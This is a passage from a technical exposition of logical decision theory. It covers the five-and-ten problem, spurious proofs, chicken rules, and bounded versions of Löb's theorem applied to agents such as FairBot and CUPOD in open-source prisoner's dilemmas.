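A sound proof system doesn't protect this agent. Every proof it accepts is valid and every conclusion it acts on is true, yet whoever writes Q decides what it does. The agent never uses its own method of deciding, however good that method is. Slepnev concludes that a UDT agent can't rely on just any proof searcher that returns valid arguments.

In the comments, Nesov attributes the problem to Q rejecting genuine proofs and accepting only a spurious one, and to the agent then acting on what Q returns. He calls Q's selectiveness "motivated skepticism". An ordinary search accepts any proof of the right form, so it would stop at a genuine proof that the ten is best if it found that proof first.

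The example therefore doesn't show that an agent searching in an ordinary order would meet the spurious proof first. Slepnev still worries about this because someone could write a bad searcher by accident. Suppose the universe runs a long computation before it pays 10 for the ten. A genuine proof that the ten is best becomes longer, because it has to establish how that computation ends. The proof of X stays about the same length, because X concerns the ten only in a case that doesn't arise, so the proof can ignore the computation. A searcher that starts with the action likely to have the shorter proofs would then start with the five. If it looks for a proof that the five is best before it considers the ten, it does just what Q does.

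The same shortcut can also give the right answer. If the long computation ends with a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the five is better, and the agent takes it because of a proof that doesn't use the ten's actual payoff.

Orthonormal asked whether one could mislead an agent with no malicious supplier, by changing only the universe. Suppose the agent goes through proofs by length and acts on the first that recommends an action. Could one write U so that a chosen spurious proof comes first? Slepnev replied that he didn't know. Another commenter, gRR, made several attempts, and the ways they failed are instructive:

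- In an early version, the universe searches for a proof of X and pays accordingly. Slepnev objected that □X → X is no longer evident, because the agent might find some other recommendation earlier and act on that.
- gRR then had the universe falsify every rival. If it found a short proof that action a is best with payoff u, it would pay u − 1 for a and u + 1 for anything else. This rules out rivals only if the proof system is consistent, and a Löbian argument inside PA can't assume that.
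- A later version looked for X before looking for rivals. This made X provable whatever the agent was, but gRR noticed that the universe then always pays 5 for the five and 0 for the ten. The five had become the best action, so the proof misled nobody.

In another attempt, the universe searched for proofs in PA with an added consistency axiom, but Slepnev found a counterexample to one step of the argument. The thread contains no further discussion of this attempt.

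Orthonormal also asked whether a universe could make an agent's oracle reject the genuine statement about an action and accept a spurious one. The universe that pays 10 for taking the ten only if PA is consistent does this to the ten-first version of modal UDT.

Another suggestion in the thread was to give the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that PA could never prove that the agent won't take a given action. Slepnev thought that the agent would lose exact statements such as "A takes the ten", but could easily compare expected payoffs instead. He saw a worse difficulty in problems that contain several copies of the agent, such as Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's program. If all the copies share one source of randomness, the problem description already specifies where the copies are, which the agent was supposed to work out. If each copy has its own source,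 a random change in one gives no information about the others, and the agent still has to answer the original logical question.

### Building the proof without a search

Q is extremely slow because the number of texts it must check grows exponentially with their length. Slepnev asked whether a "Henkin-style" Q could construct the proof directly, perhaps by following the steps of Löb's theorem. He had first tried to write Q this way and failed.

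The proof of Löb's theorem shows how to turn any proof of □X → X into a proof of X without searching. But if one replaces Q's search with an instruction to print this proof, the agent receives its input from a new program, while X is still a statement about the old Q. The new program needs a new X, and □X → X is harder to prove for it, because the old Q was certain to find a proof of X if there was one, whereas a program that prints a fixed text has to print the right text.

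gRR sketched a program that prints three pieces in a row:

1. a proof that if Q's output is a valid proof of X, then X is true
2. a proof that Q's output is a valid proof of X
3. the sentence X

If the first two pieces are valid, X follows from them, so the whole text is a proof of X. The first piece is easy because it repeats the reasoning about what the agent does with a valid proof. The second must prove that the whole output, including itself, is valid. gRR proposed using the fact that a proof of "if B then C", followed by a proof of B and then by C, is a proof of C. That reduces the validity of the whole to the validity of its pieces, but the second piece must still prove its own validity. Nobody in the thread solved this problem, so the question of a fast Q remained open there.

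### The chicken rule when searches are finite

For an agent with an oracle, the chicken rule keeps PA from refuting any action. An ordinary program can't achieve this, because writing out its run gives a proof of what it does, and so refutes every other action. A commenter on Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits*, posted the same month, assumed that an agent with a sound proof system would never generate spurious proofs. Slepnev answered that such proofs always exist, and that the challenge is to keep the agent from finding one before it returns a value.

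Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, presents the rule as a case of the argument that no program can predict, for every program, whether it halts. Given a supposed universal predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. An agent can treat its own proof search as the predictor, and it needs to do so only until it has made its decision.

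In the five-and-ten problem, the proofs of t → U = 10 and ¬t → U = 5 use only the source code of U. One can therefore write them down and measure them before settling the details of the agent. Let L be the length of the longer one. Nesov's agent comes to this:

```
A:  for each action a:
        if a proof of length at most M shows that A does not take a:
            take a
    go through proofs in order of length until each action a
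        has a proof of "A takes a → U = u" for some u
    take the action with the highest u
```

Nesov counts steps of the search instead of proof lengths, but the two limits are related in the same way. The search for payoffs ends by length L, because the genuine proofs are no longer than that. The search for proofs about the agent's own action has to go up to length M, which is 2L plus a few lines.

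Suppose the agent found a spurious proof of t → U = 0 before the genuine proof of t → U = 10, with neither proof longer than L. Joining the two and adding that 0 is not 10 gives a proof of ¬t barely longer than 2L. The first lines of the program would have found this proof and made the agent take the ten. PA would then prove both ¬t and t, since the agent's run can be written out as a proof of t. PA is consistent, so the agent finds no spurious proof. It compares 10 with 5 and takes the ten.

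This argument needs only the consistency of PA, while the argument for the oracle version of the rule needed soundness. This is because PA can check the result of a finite search by going through its steps, but it can't verify an oracle's answer that no proof exists.

If M were only L, the agent still could not foresee its own choice while looking for payoffs, but the argument against spurious proofs would fail. Suppose the genuine proof of t → U = 10 has 1,000 characters and a spurious proof of t → U = 0 has 900. Together they give a refutation of t with about 1,900 characters, which a check that stops at 1,000 may miss. The shorter check does catch every spurious proof that first derives ¬t and then draws an arbitrary conclusion from it, because such a proof contains a shorter proof of ¬t. Slepnev's proof of X shows that a spurious proof need not have this form. In the Löbian argument,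 ¬t appears only under the assumption □X, and PA proves ¬t without that assumption only after combining X with the genuine statement t → U = 10.

The rule also means that anyone's proof of t must be longer than M characters, because the agent takes the ten and would have taken the five if there were a shorter proof. The proof made by writing out the run is much longer than M, since it has to include the agent's search through every text of up to M characters.

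A commenter, endoself, pointed out that the choice of M could be circular. M is part of the agent's source code, so increasing it could lengthen the proofs about the agent and thus increase L. Nesov agreed that this could happen, though it doesn't in his example. Choosing M requires an upper bound on L that still holds after M is set. Such a bound is easy to find if M enters the proofs only as a numeral, since a large number can be written in few digits. But if the proofs had to follow the agent's run step by step, they would always be longer than M, and no M would be large enough.

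The rule would also have protected the agent that receives its proof from Q. Suppose that before obeying a proof, this agent searches for proofs about its own action up to the combined length of the supplied proof and the genuine proof of t → U = 10, plus a few lines. Suppose also that Q stops searching after some limit and returns nothing, so the agent always runs. If Q returned a proof of X, the agent would find a proof of ¬t within its search limit and take the ten, and PA would be inconsistent. So Q returns nothing, and the agent decides by its own method.

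### An agent without proof limits

Nesov's agent needs an M that someone has worked out from the lengths of the genuine proofs. Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* lets the agent set the limit itself, by searching for payoffs before it applies the chicken rule:

```
A:  1. search for proofs of "A takes a → U = u"
           until each action a has at least one
    2. let L be the length of the longest proof found
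       for each action a:
           if a proof shorter than 10^L shows that A does not take a:
               take a
    3. take the action with the highest u found in step 1
```

Suppose step 1 finds a spurious proof of t → U = 0. The proof must include its conclusion, which contains U, so L is probably greater than the length of U's source code. In a problem this simple, the genuine proof of t → U = 10 is not much longer than the source code, so its length is well below 10^L, and so is the length of the proof of ¬t obtained by combining the two. Step 2 then makes the agent take the ten, although PA has proved that it doesn't. Since this can't happen, step 1 finds no spurious proof about the ten. The same reasoning rules out a spurious proof about the five, so the agent takes the ten.

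Nesov's comment describes the design as a combination of two ideas that are each weak alone. One is to trust the shortest proof about an action, which is unconvincing if a rival proof is only slightly longer. The other is to use the chicken rule to push rival proofs beyond a given length, which requires knowing that length in advance. Slepnev's agent takes the first proofs it finds and then, in Nesov's words, "actively defend[s]" them against close competition. Step 2 checks that rival proofs are long, and its presence in the program also makes them long.

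The limit 10^L is far higher than the doubling argument requires when the genuine proofs are about as long as the spurious ones. A reader asked whether L + 1 would be enough. Slepnev thought it should work well enough in practice, and said the faster growth was more for "psychological reassurance" and for making the agent easier to reason about. A limit of L + 1 is guaranteed to catch only the spurious proofs that derive ¬t along the way, which is the gap already described.

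The agent can go wrong in problems where spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than genuine ones. Slepnev expected that one could construct such problems but hadn't found any. His later example of a universe with a long computation suggests how one might arise. A short program can run for more than 10^L steps before it pays 10 for the ten, and the genuine proof may then be too long for step 2 to find. This removes the argument that the agent is safe, but it doesn't prove that the agent takes the five. The Löbian argument would also require PA to prove that step 2 finds nothing, and that proof might be much longer than the spurious proof it is meant to support. One reader cited a result that for each n, set theory has a proof, of length polynomial in n, that it has no contradiction of length n or less. With n near 10^L, such a proof could be far longer than L.

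Slepnev also acknowledges that the argument depends on how U is written and may fail for a logically equivalent program. He doesn't regard this as a defect. Two programs without inputs are equivalent if they return the same value, so the five-and-ten universe with an agent that takes the ten is equivalent to a program that just returns 10, which contains no choice.

### Predictors with little time

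The finite chicken rule ensures that no short proof shows which action the agent takes, but statements of the form "if I take this action, this follows" remain easy to prove. Nesov notes that this is enough for two copies of an agent to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The rule causes trouble in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent is powerful and the predictor can search only through short proofs. A commenter on Slepnev's post observed that if the predictor had a short proof that the agent takes only one box, the agent would find it too, and the rule would make it take both. So the predictor has no such proof and leaves the opaque box empty. Slepnev replied that the predictor in his own version uses a stronger theory, so a proof that is short for the predictor may be long for the agent, but that this agent design provably fails there too.

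Nesov proposed applying the rule to the predictor. The agent would take both boxes if it proved, within a small number of steps, that the predictor fills the opaque box. It then couldn't prove early on what the predictor does. It might still prove what the predictor does *if* the agent takes one box, and that might keep the agent simple enough for the weak predictor to reason about. Wei Dai asked how an agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov answered that the post doesn't offer a complete algorithm, and he listed proving that the agent takes one box as an open problem.

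## An agent with a proof limit, and the parametric bounded version of Löb's theorem

The finite agents of Nesov and Slepnev rely on a chicken rule to keep spurious proofs out of reach. Demski and Garrabrant's agent, whose default is the ten, has no such rule, and with an oracle it takes the five because Löb's theorem guarantees a spurious proof. Suppose it has a proof limit k instead of an oracle:

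```
A:  go through all proofs of at most k characters
    if one of them proves P, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

P is again the sentence (¬t → U = 5) and (t → U = 0). If k is tiny, no proof of P fits within the limit and the agent takes the ten. If k is large, the agent takes the five, so an agent does not need impossible powers to go wrong. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Andrew Critch of MIRI asked in a series of blog posts whether players of the prisoner's dilemma with a large proof limit behave like players with no limit, and he used this theorem to answer the question.

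### Provability with a proof limit

Let □⟨n⟩φ mean "φ has a proof of at most n characters". Critch counts characters rather than lines because a single line can be too long for a machine to store. Unlike □φ, □⟨n⟩φ is always provable or refutable in PA, since there are only finitely many texts to check. If φ has no proof of at most n characters, PA can prove this, but that proof may be much longer than n characters.

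PA can prove □⟨k⟩P → P from the agent's source code, by the reasoning used for the oracle version. Löb's theorem needs the stronger premise □P → P. To prove that, PA would have to rule out the case where P has a proof but no short one, in which the agent would miss the proof and take the ten. Critch's post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* makes this point about a version of FairBot that considers proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters. PA can prove that this FairBot would cooperate if there were a short proof of cooperation, but that is not enough for Löb's theorem.

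The theorem's proof doesn't carry over directly either. The three facts about □ that it uses have counterparts with limits, but applying them makes the proofs longer. If φ → ψ has a proof of a characters and φ has one of b characters, then ψ has one of a + b characters plus a constant. If φ has a proof of n characters, then proving that such a proof exists takes some larger number of characters, E(n). Löb's argument applies these steps several times, and the final proof has to fit within the agent's limit.

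### Two earlier results

Before Critch, Slepnev sketched bounded versions of Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem. The first concerns a theory T that includes PA. If T proves in n symbols that it cannot prove a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols, where f is a certain fast-growing function, then T is inconsistent.

The proof uses a program that searches through proofs slightly longer than n for one that settles whether the program will print anything, and then does the opposite. If the program found such a proof, T would contain a proof of a contradiction of roughly exponential length, since one could write out the program's run. T has already proved that it has no contradiction of that length, so it can prove, in little more than n symbols, that the program finds nothing and prints nothing. The program's search reaches this proof, so the program prints something and T is inconsistent.

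Slepnev then obtained a bounded Löb's theorem by adding the negation of a sentence S to T. If T has an n-symbol proof that S is true whenever S has a proof of up to f(n) symbols, then T proves S. But f(n) is more than exponential in n, and here n is the length of a proof that mentions the agent's limit, k. Writing k usually takes about log k symbols, so f(n) can easily exceed k. The result covers limits with unusually short descriptions, such as a tower of exponents, but not every large k.

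Logicians had sharper results about consistency. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) presents a theorem of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák on the sentence "T has no contradiction of length up to m". The shortest proof of this sentence in T has at least m^ε characters, for some ε above 0, and at most a number polynomial in m. The lower bound implies Gödel's second theorem, because if T proved its own consistency, it could prove the sentence for any particular m by filling in the number. This would add only about log m characters, so the proof would be shorter than the lower bound allows for large m. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) describes the upper bound as showing that a strong enough theory can certify its own bounded consistency with a proof of polynomial length.

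In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch says he probably could have used Pudlák's work if the agents' source code hadn't referred to the lengths of proofs about them. The difficulty arises in repeating Slepnev's last step, because adding the negation of "the agent with limit k takes a certain action" to PA gives a different theory for each k, while Pudlák's bounds describe one fixed theory as m grows.

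### Critch's theorem

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, treats k as a variable and proves something about all large k at once. He assumes a first-order proof system S that

- can represent every computable function,
- can write a number k in about log k symbols,
- allows a proof to define abbreviations and use them.

PA meets these conditions if it writes numbers in binary and permits abbreviations. The conditions keep large numbers from inflating proofs. A numeral with many digits needs to appear only once, where the proof introduces an abbreviation for it.

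The system's *proof expansion function* E measures the cost of reasoning about proofs. It has to be large enough that S proves

□⟨n⟩φ → □⟨E(n)⟩□⟨n⟩φ

for every φ. To say that one function *outgrows* another means that it eventually exceeds every constant multiple of the other.

**Theorem (parametric bounded Löb).** Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable. Let f be a computable function that outgrows E(C log k) for every constant C. If S proves

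for all k, □⟨f(k)⟩p(k) → p(k),

then there is a number k̂ such that S proves

for all k > k̂, p(k).

S only needs to prove the premise for all k above some number, since one can set f(k) to 0 for the others. Critch expects E to be linear in a well-designed proof system, because checking each line of a proof mainly means comparing strings. In that case, f only has to outgrow log k. An agent with limit k corresponds to f(k) = k, which easily outgrows log k.

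The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the refereed version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch 2019). Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell use a special case of its theorem, in which E is linear, in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022).

### The proof, with its lengths

The proof follows Löb's, with a limit on the box in the self-referential sentence. Choose a function g that outgrows log k, but slowly enough that f(k) outgrows E(g(k)). If E is linear and f(k) = k, for example, g(k) = (log k)² will do. A version of Gödel's diagonal method for formulas with a variable supplies a formula ψ(k) such that S proves, for all k,

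ψ(k) ↔ (□⟨g(k)⟩ψ(k) → p(k)).

1. The proof of this equivalence has a fixed length, because it covers all k at once. Filling in a particular k adds about log k characters. So each instance has a proof of O(log k) characters, meaning at most a constant multiple of log k for large k.
2. Suppose □⟨g(k)⟩ψ(k). Joining this proof of ψ(k) to the instance from line 1 gives a proof of □⟨g(k)⟩ψ(k) → p(k) with g(k) + O(log k) characters.
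3. S can check the supposed proof of ψ(k), so □⟨g(k)⟩ψ(k) has a proof of E(g(k)) characters.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give a proof of p(k) with g(k) + E(g(k)) + O(log k) characters. For large k this is less than f(k), so □⟨f(k)⟩p(k), and the premise of the theorem gives p(k).
5. So S proves □⟨g(k)⟩ψ(k) → p(k) for all large k. By the equivalence, this is ψ(k).
6. Lines 1 to 5 make up a single proof of fixed length. Its instance for a particular k has O(log k) characters, which is less than g(k) for large k. S can verify this, so it proves □⟨g(k)⟩ψ(k).
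7. Lines 5 and 6 give p(k) for all k above some k̂.

Line 6 requires the function g to be large enough to accommodate the proof of ψ(k), while line 4 requires it to be small enough that checking such a proof stays within f(k). The growth condition on f makes both possible. When k is 10¹⁰⁰ and g(k) is (log k)², with logarithms to base 2, the box in ψ covers proofs of up to about 110,000 characters, a tiny fraction of the agent's limit.

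Lines 4 and 6 compare functions "for large k". The argument takes place inside S, so these comparisons have to be provable in S as well as true. The proofs are straightforward when f(k) = k and E is linear, but for an arbitrary computable f, S may be unable to prove that f ever overtakes E(g(k)). This provability condition appears to be what *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls the "internal domination" that the theorem requires. The survey includes establishing it for a specific proof system as part of an open problem.

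### Players that cooperate, and players that defect

Critch mainly applies the theorem to FairBot with a proof limit, which cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself". By the definition of FairBot, S proves □⟨k⟩p(k) → p(k) for all k, so the theorem applies with f(k) = k. For every k above some threshold, two copies of FairBot with limit k therefore cooperate with each other.

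Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists this question, and that all of them at first gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. Most expected each copy to search for a proof about the other and reach its limit without finding one.

Two players with very different limits might fail to cooperate, because the proof one player needs about the other has to include the other's limit. Critch therefore lets each player extend its search by G(ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the opponent's source code. He shows that if G grows fast enough, any two such players cooperate once both their limits are above some threshold, even if different people wrote them in different ways. The condition is G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), for an f that outgrows E(C log k) for every C but grows more slowly than k. If E is linear, f(k) = (log k)² meets these requirements,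 so G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough.

The theorem applies whether or not the result is good. Critch, Dennis and Russell apply it to CUPOD, which *cooperates unless* it finds a *proof of defection* by its opponent. For large k, CUPOD defects against itself, even though it looks more generous than FairBot. A proof that it defects would make it defect, and from this fact the theorem yields a proof that it does.

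IndignationBot, another of Critch's players, is closer to the five-and-ten problem. It defects if and only if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Against an opponent that always cooperates, this implication is true only if IndignationBot itself defects, which makes it vacuously true. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* reports that for large k, IndignationBot finds a proof anyway and defects. An agent that refuses the ten because it has proved "if I take the ten, I get 0" reasons the same way.

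### Stevens's objection

Stevens objected to the fourth version of Critch's preprint in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* (July 2016). He allowed that the theorem might be true and the proof correct, but doubted that we could learn anything from it about agents we could run. PA has non-standard models, which no set of first-order axioms can exclude. Stevens argued that if an agent reasons in such a model, the threshold k̂ and the codes of the proofs might be larger than every natural number. FairBot would then cooperate only for limits that we would regard as infinite.

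The final version of the preprint, from the following month, doesn't discuss non-standard models, but the theorem as stated there already answers the objection. The threshold k̂ is an ordinary number, the point from which certain functions exceed others, and not an element of a model in which the agent works. S proves p(k) for all k above k̂. This proof is an ordinary finite text, and so is the proof of each instance. Because PA is sound, p(k) is true of the natural numbers, and nothing more is needed for a program that searches through finite texts. Even if we knew only that PA proves "there is a threshold", soundness would give us an ordinary number as the threshold.

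Stevens is right to ask whether the theorem applies to a limit that someone could use. Critch gives no value for k̂, and the theorem allows it to be too large for any real computer. Levine's open problem is to find the missing figures. He asks how long the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can be, given a k-character proof of the premise. A polynomial bound with explicit constants, for one standard system, would be a start. He then asks for an explicit threshold for two copies of FairBot, using what he calls "the repaired cooperation argument". The wording implies that the original argument needed a repair, but the problem statement doesn't specify where.

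### Results that still lack bounded versions

In 2014, Barasz and colleagues proved their theorems for players with oracles. They said the results would also hold for real algorithms "with the right parameters", since bounded variants of Löb's theorem were well known. In April 2021 they updated the paper to say that bounded analogues of its results had not yet been proved.

By then Critch had published a proof for FairBot against itself, so the note is too sweeping about that result, though it is fair about the others. PrudentBot, for example, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a player that always defects. To show that FairBot passes the second test, one has to show that FairBot's search finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. With oracles this follows at once from the consistency of PA, but with proof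 limits the length of the proof matters too. PA+1 has a short proof that a search of length k finds no such falsehood, because the consistency of PA is one of its axioms. In PA itself, the corresponding proof gets longer as a power of k, by Pudlák's lower bound. Critch's theorem concerns searches that succeed, so it doesn't cover proofs that a search will fail.

The difference shows up when FairBot plays CUPOD. For the oracle versions, let a be "FairBot cooperates" and b be "CUPOD cooperates", so that a ↔ □b and b ↔ ¬□¬a. At step 0, a is true and b is false. From step 1 on, a is false and b is true, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. For the versions with proof limits, Critch, Dennis and Russell list the outcome as an open problem.

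Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled it for a particular proof system. They added two symbols to PA, one for cooperating and one for defecting, with an axiom that one of them denotes 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging them in FairBot's source code gives CUPOD, so the two take opposite actions when they play each other. If FairBot cooperated, it would have proved that CUPOD cooperates. Since the system is sound, CUPOD would then cooperate too, and their actions wouldn't be opposite. So for every k, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, as in the oracle version. The argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, but it depends on the symmetry built into the system.

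Duclaux and colleagues also checked their results in Lean 4, including FairBot's cooperation with itself. As far as they know, nobody had formalized this kind of game with resource limits before. Their version of the bounded Löb's theorem assumes that checking proofs inside the system has polynomial cost. They resolve several other problems from the 2022 paper and refute one of its examples. Where an outcome depends on an open question about proof length, they prove in Lean only how the outcome depends on the answer. This recent preprint fills part of the gap that the 2021 note describes, but it covers a library of specific players rather than proving general theorems about modal agents, as the original paper does.

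### Payor's lemma

Another way to avoid the difficulties of Löb's theorem is to give agents a different condition to check. Payor's lemma says that if PA proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then PA proves φ. The proof is only a few lines long:

1. φ implies □φ → φ, so □φ implies □(□φ → φ).
2. By the premise, □φ therefore implies φ.
3. PA has just proved □φ → φ, so it proves □(□φ → φ).
4. By the premise again, φ.

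This proof uses only the first two facts about □. It needs no self-referential sentence and no proof that a provable statement is provably provable, so a version with proof limits avoids the increase from n to E(n). But it requires a stronger premise. FairBot acts on a proof that its opponent cooperates, while a player suited to Payor's lemma has to act on a proof of the conditional "if cooperation is provable, we cooperate". The lemma therefore helps someone designing players to cooperate. It doesn't directly show what the agent at the start of this section does, because that agent acts on a proof of P and would ignore a proof of □P → P.

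### The five-and-ten problem when the bad value comes first

Critch doesn't apply his theorem to the five-and-ten problem, but the application is short. P(k) is the sentence P about the agent with limit k, whose source code contains k as a parameter. PA proves □⟨k⟩P(k) → P(k) for all k. If E is linear, or even polynomial, k grows faster than E(C log k), so the theorem applies with f(k) = k. For all k above some k̂, PA proves P(k). Since U is 10 if the agent takes the ten, P(k) can be true only if the agent takes the five.

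The agent also finds the proof it needs. PA's general proof about all k > k̂ has a fixed length, and substituting a particular k adds about log k characters. For large k, the resulting proof is far shorter than the limit, so raising k further does not help this agent.

Benson-Tilsen's agent with the search order (0, 5) takes slightly more care. Replace each question to its oracle with a search through all proofs of at most k characters, and let p(k) be "the agent with limit k takes the five". We can apply the theorem with f(k) = k/2:

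1. Suppose the agent's taking the five has a proof of at most k/2 characters. This proof refutes t, so adding about log k characters to it gives a proof of t → U = 0. For large k, the result fits within the limit.
2. The agent asks about 0 first for the ten. It searches all proofs up to the limit, so it finds one and stores 0.
3. The genuine proof of ¬t → U = 5 takes a fixed number of characters plus about log k. The agent asks about 5 first for the five, so it finds this proof and stores 5.
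4. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the five.

PA can carry out this argument for all k above some number, which satisfies the premise. Since k/2 also meets the growth condition, the agent takes the five for every sufficiently large k.

Lines 2 and 3 correspond to the two steps Benson-Tilsen marked as doubtful. Both hold because the agent completes its search for one value before it considers the next. If it searched for all the proofs together, it might find t → U = 10 first and never store 0.

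### When the best value comes first

Modal UDT with a proof limit checks whether either action provably leads to 10 before it considers any lower payoff. If it checks the ten first, it takes the ten once k is large enough to allow the genuine proof of t → U = 10. This proof needs only the source code of U, so its length is a constant plus about log k, and it uses no Löbian argument.

If the agent asks about the five first, it could go wrong only by finding a proof of ¬t → U = 10. It would then take the five, and one could prove this in PA by checking the proof and following the source code. PA would then prove both that the payoff is 5 and that it is 10. So if PA is consistent, the search finds no such proof and the agent takes the ten.

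When the agent has an oracle, PA can't prove t, the statement that the five-first version takes the ten, because t is equivalent to the consistency of PA. When the agent has a proof limit instead, PA can prove t, since the agent's run is finite. But any proof of t must be at least nearly k characters long. A proof of t needs only a small addition to become a proof of ¬t → U = 10, and if that longer proof fitted within the limit, the agent would find it and take the five, making t false.

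A proof that writes out the whole run would be exponentially long, but Friedman and Pudlák's upper bound allows a shorter one. By the argument just given, PA can prove that if it has no proof of a contradiction in up to about k + E(k) characters, then t holds. If E is polynomial, PA can prove that it has no such proof, and therefore prove t, in a number of characters polynomial in k. The corresponding sentence for the oracle version was unprovable, whereas t is provable but its proof is too long for the agent to find.

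### When the agent stops at the first proof

Neither result shows what an agent does if it searches proofs in order of length and acts on the first one that gives a payoff for each action. In the discussion of *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, Slepnev wrote that the original problem comes back if the agent stops at the first payoff table it proves. He added that "nobody knows" whether the problem comes back if the agent collects every table it can prove within a maximum proof length and rates each action by its highest listed payoff.

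When the proof limit is large enough to allow the proof of the true table, the argument for the oracle version of the second agent still works, so this agent takes the ten in the plain problem.

The doubt remains when the true table has a proof longer than k, for example because the universe runs a long computation before it pays out. A spurious table that lists 5 for the five and 0 for the ten might then have a short enough proof, though Critch's theorem doesn't show that it does. To use the theorem, PA would have to prove that the agent takes the five whenever the spurious table has a proof within the limit. But there might also be a proof within the limit for a table that lists a higher payoff for the ten. PA can't prove for all k that there is no such proof, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

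The agent that stops at the first table raises a similar problem. A proof that recommends the five makes it take the five only if no proof that recommends the ten comes earlier. If the true table has a proof of L characters, only spurious proofs shorter than L can make the agent take the five. In the plain problem, L is small and doesn't grow with k, so a theorem about sufficiently large limits doesn't establish which of the two short proofs is shorter.

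Later results by Critch and by Duclaux and colleagues leave this question open, and the answer may depend on the proof system. As a first experiment for FairBot, Levine proposes programming the search in a weak proof system, for explicitly given agents, and tabulating what they do as the limit increases. The same experiment would suit this problem.
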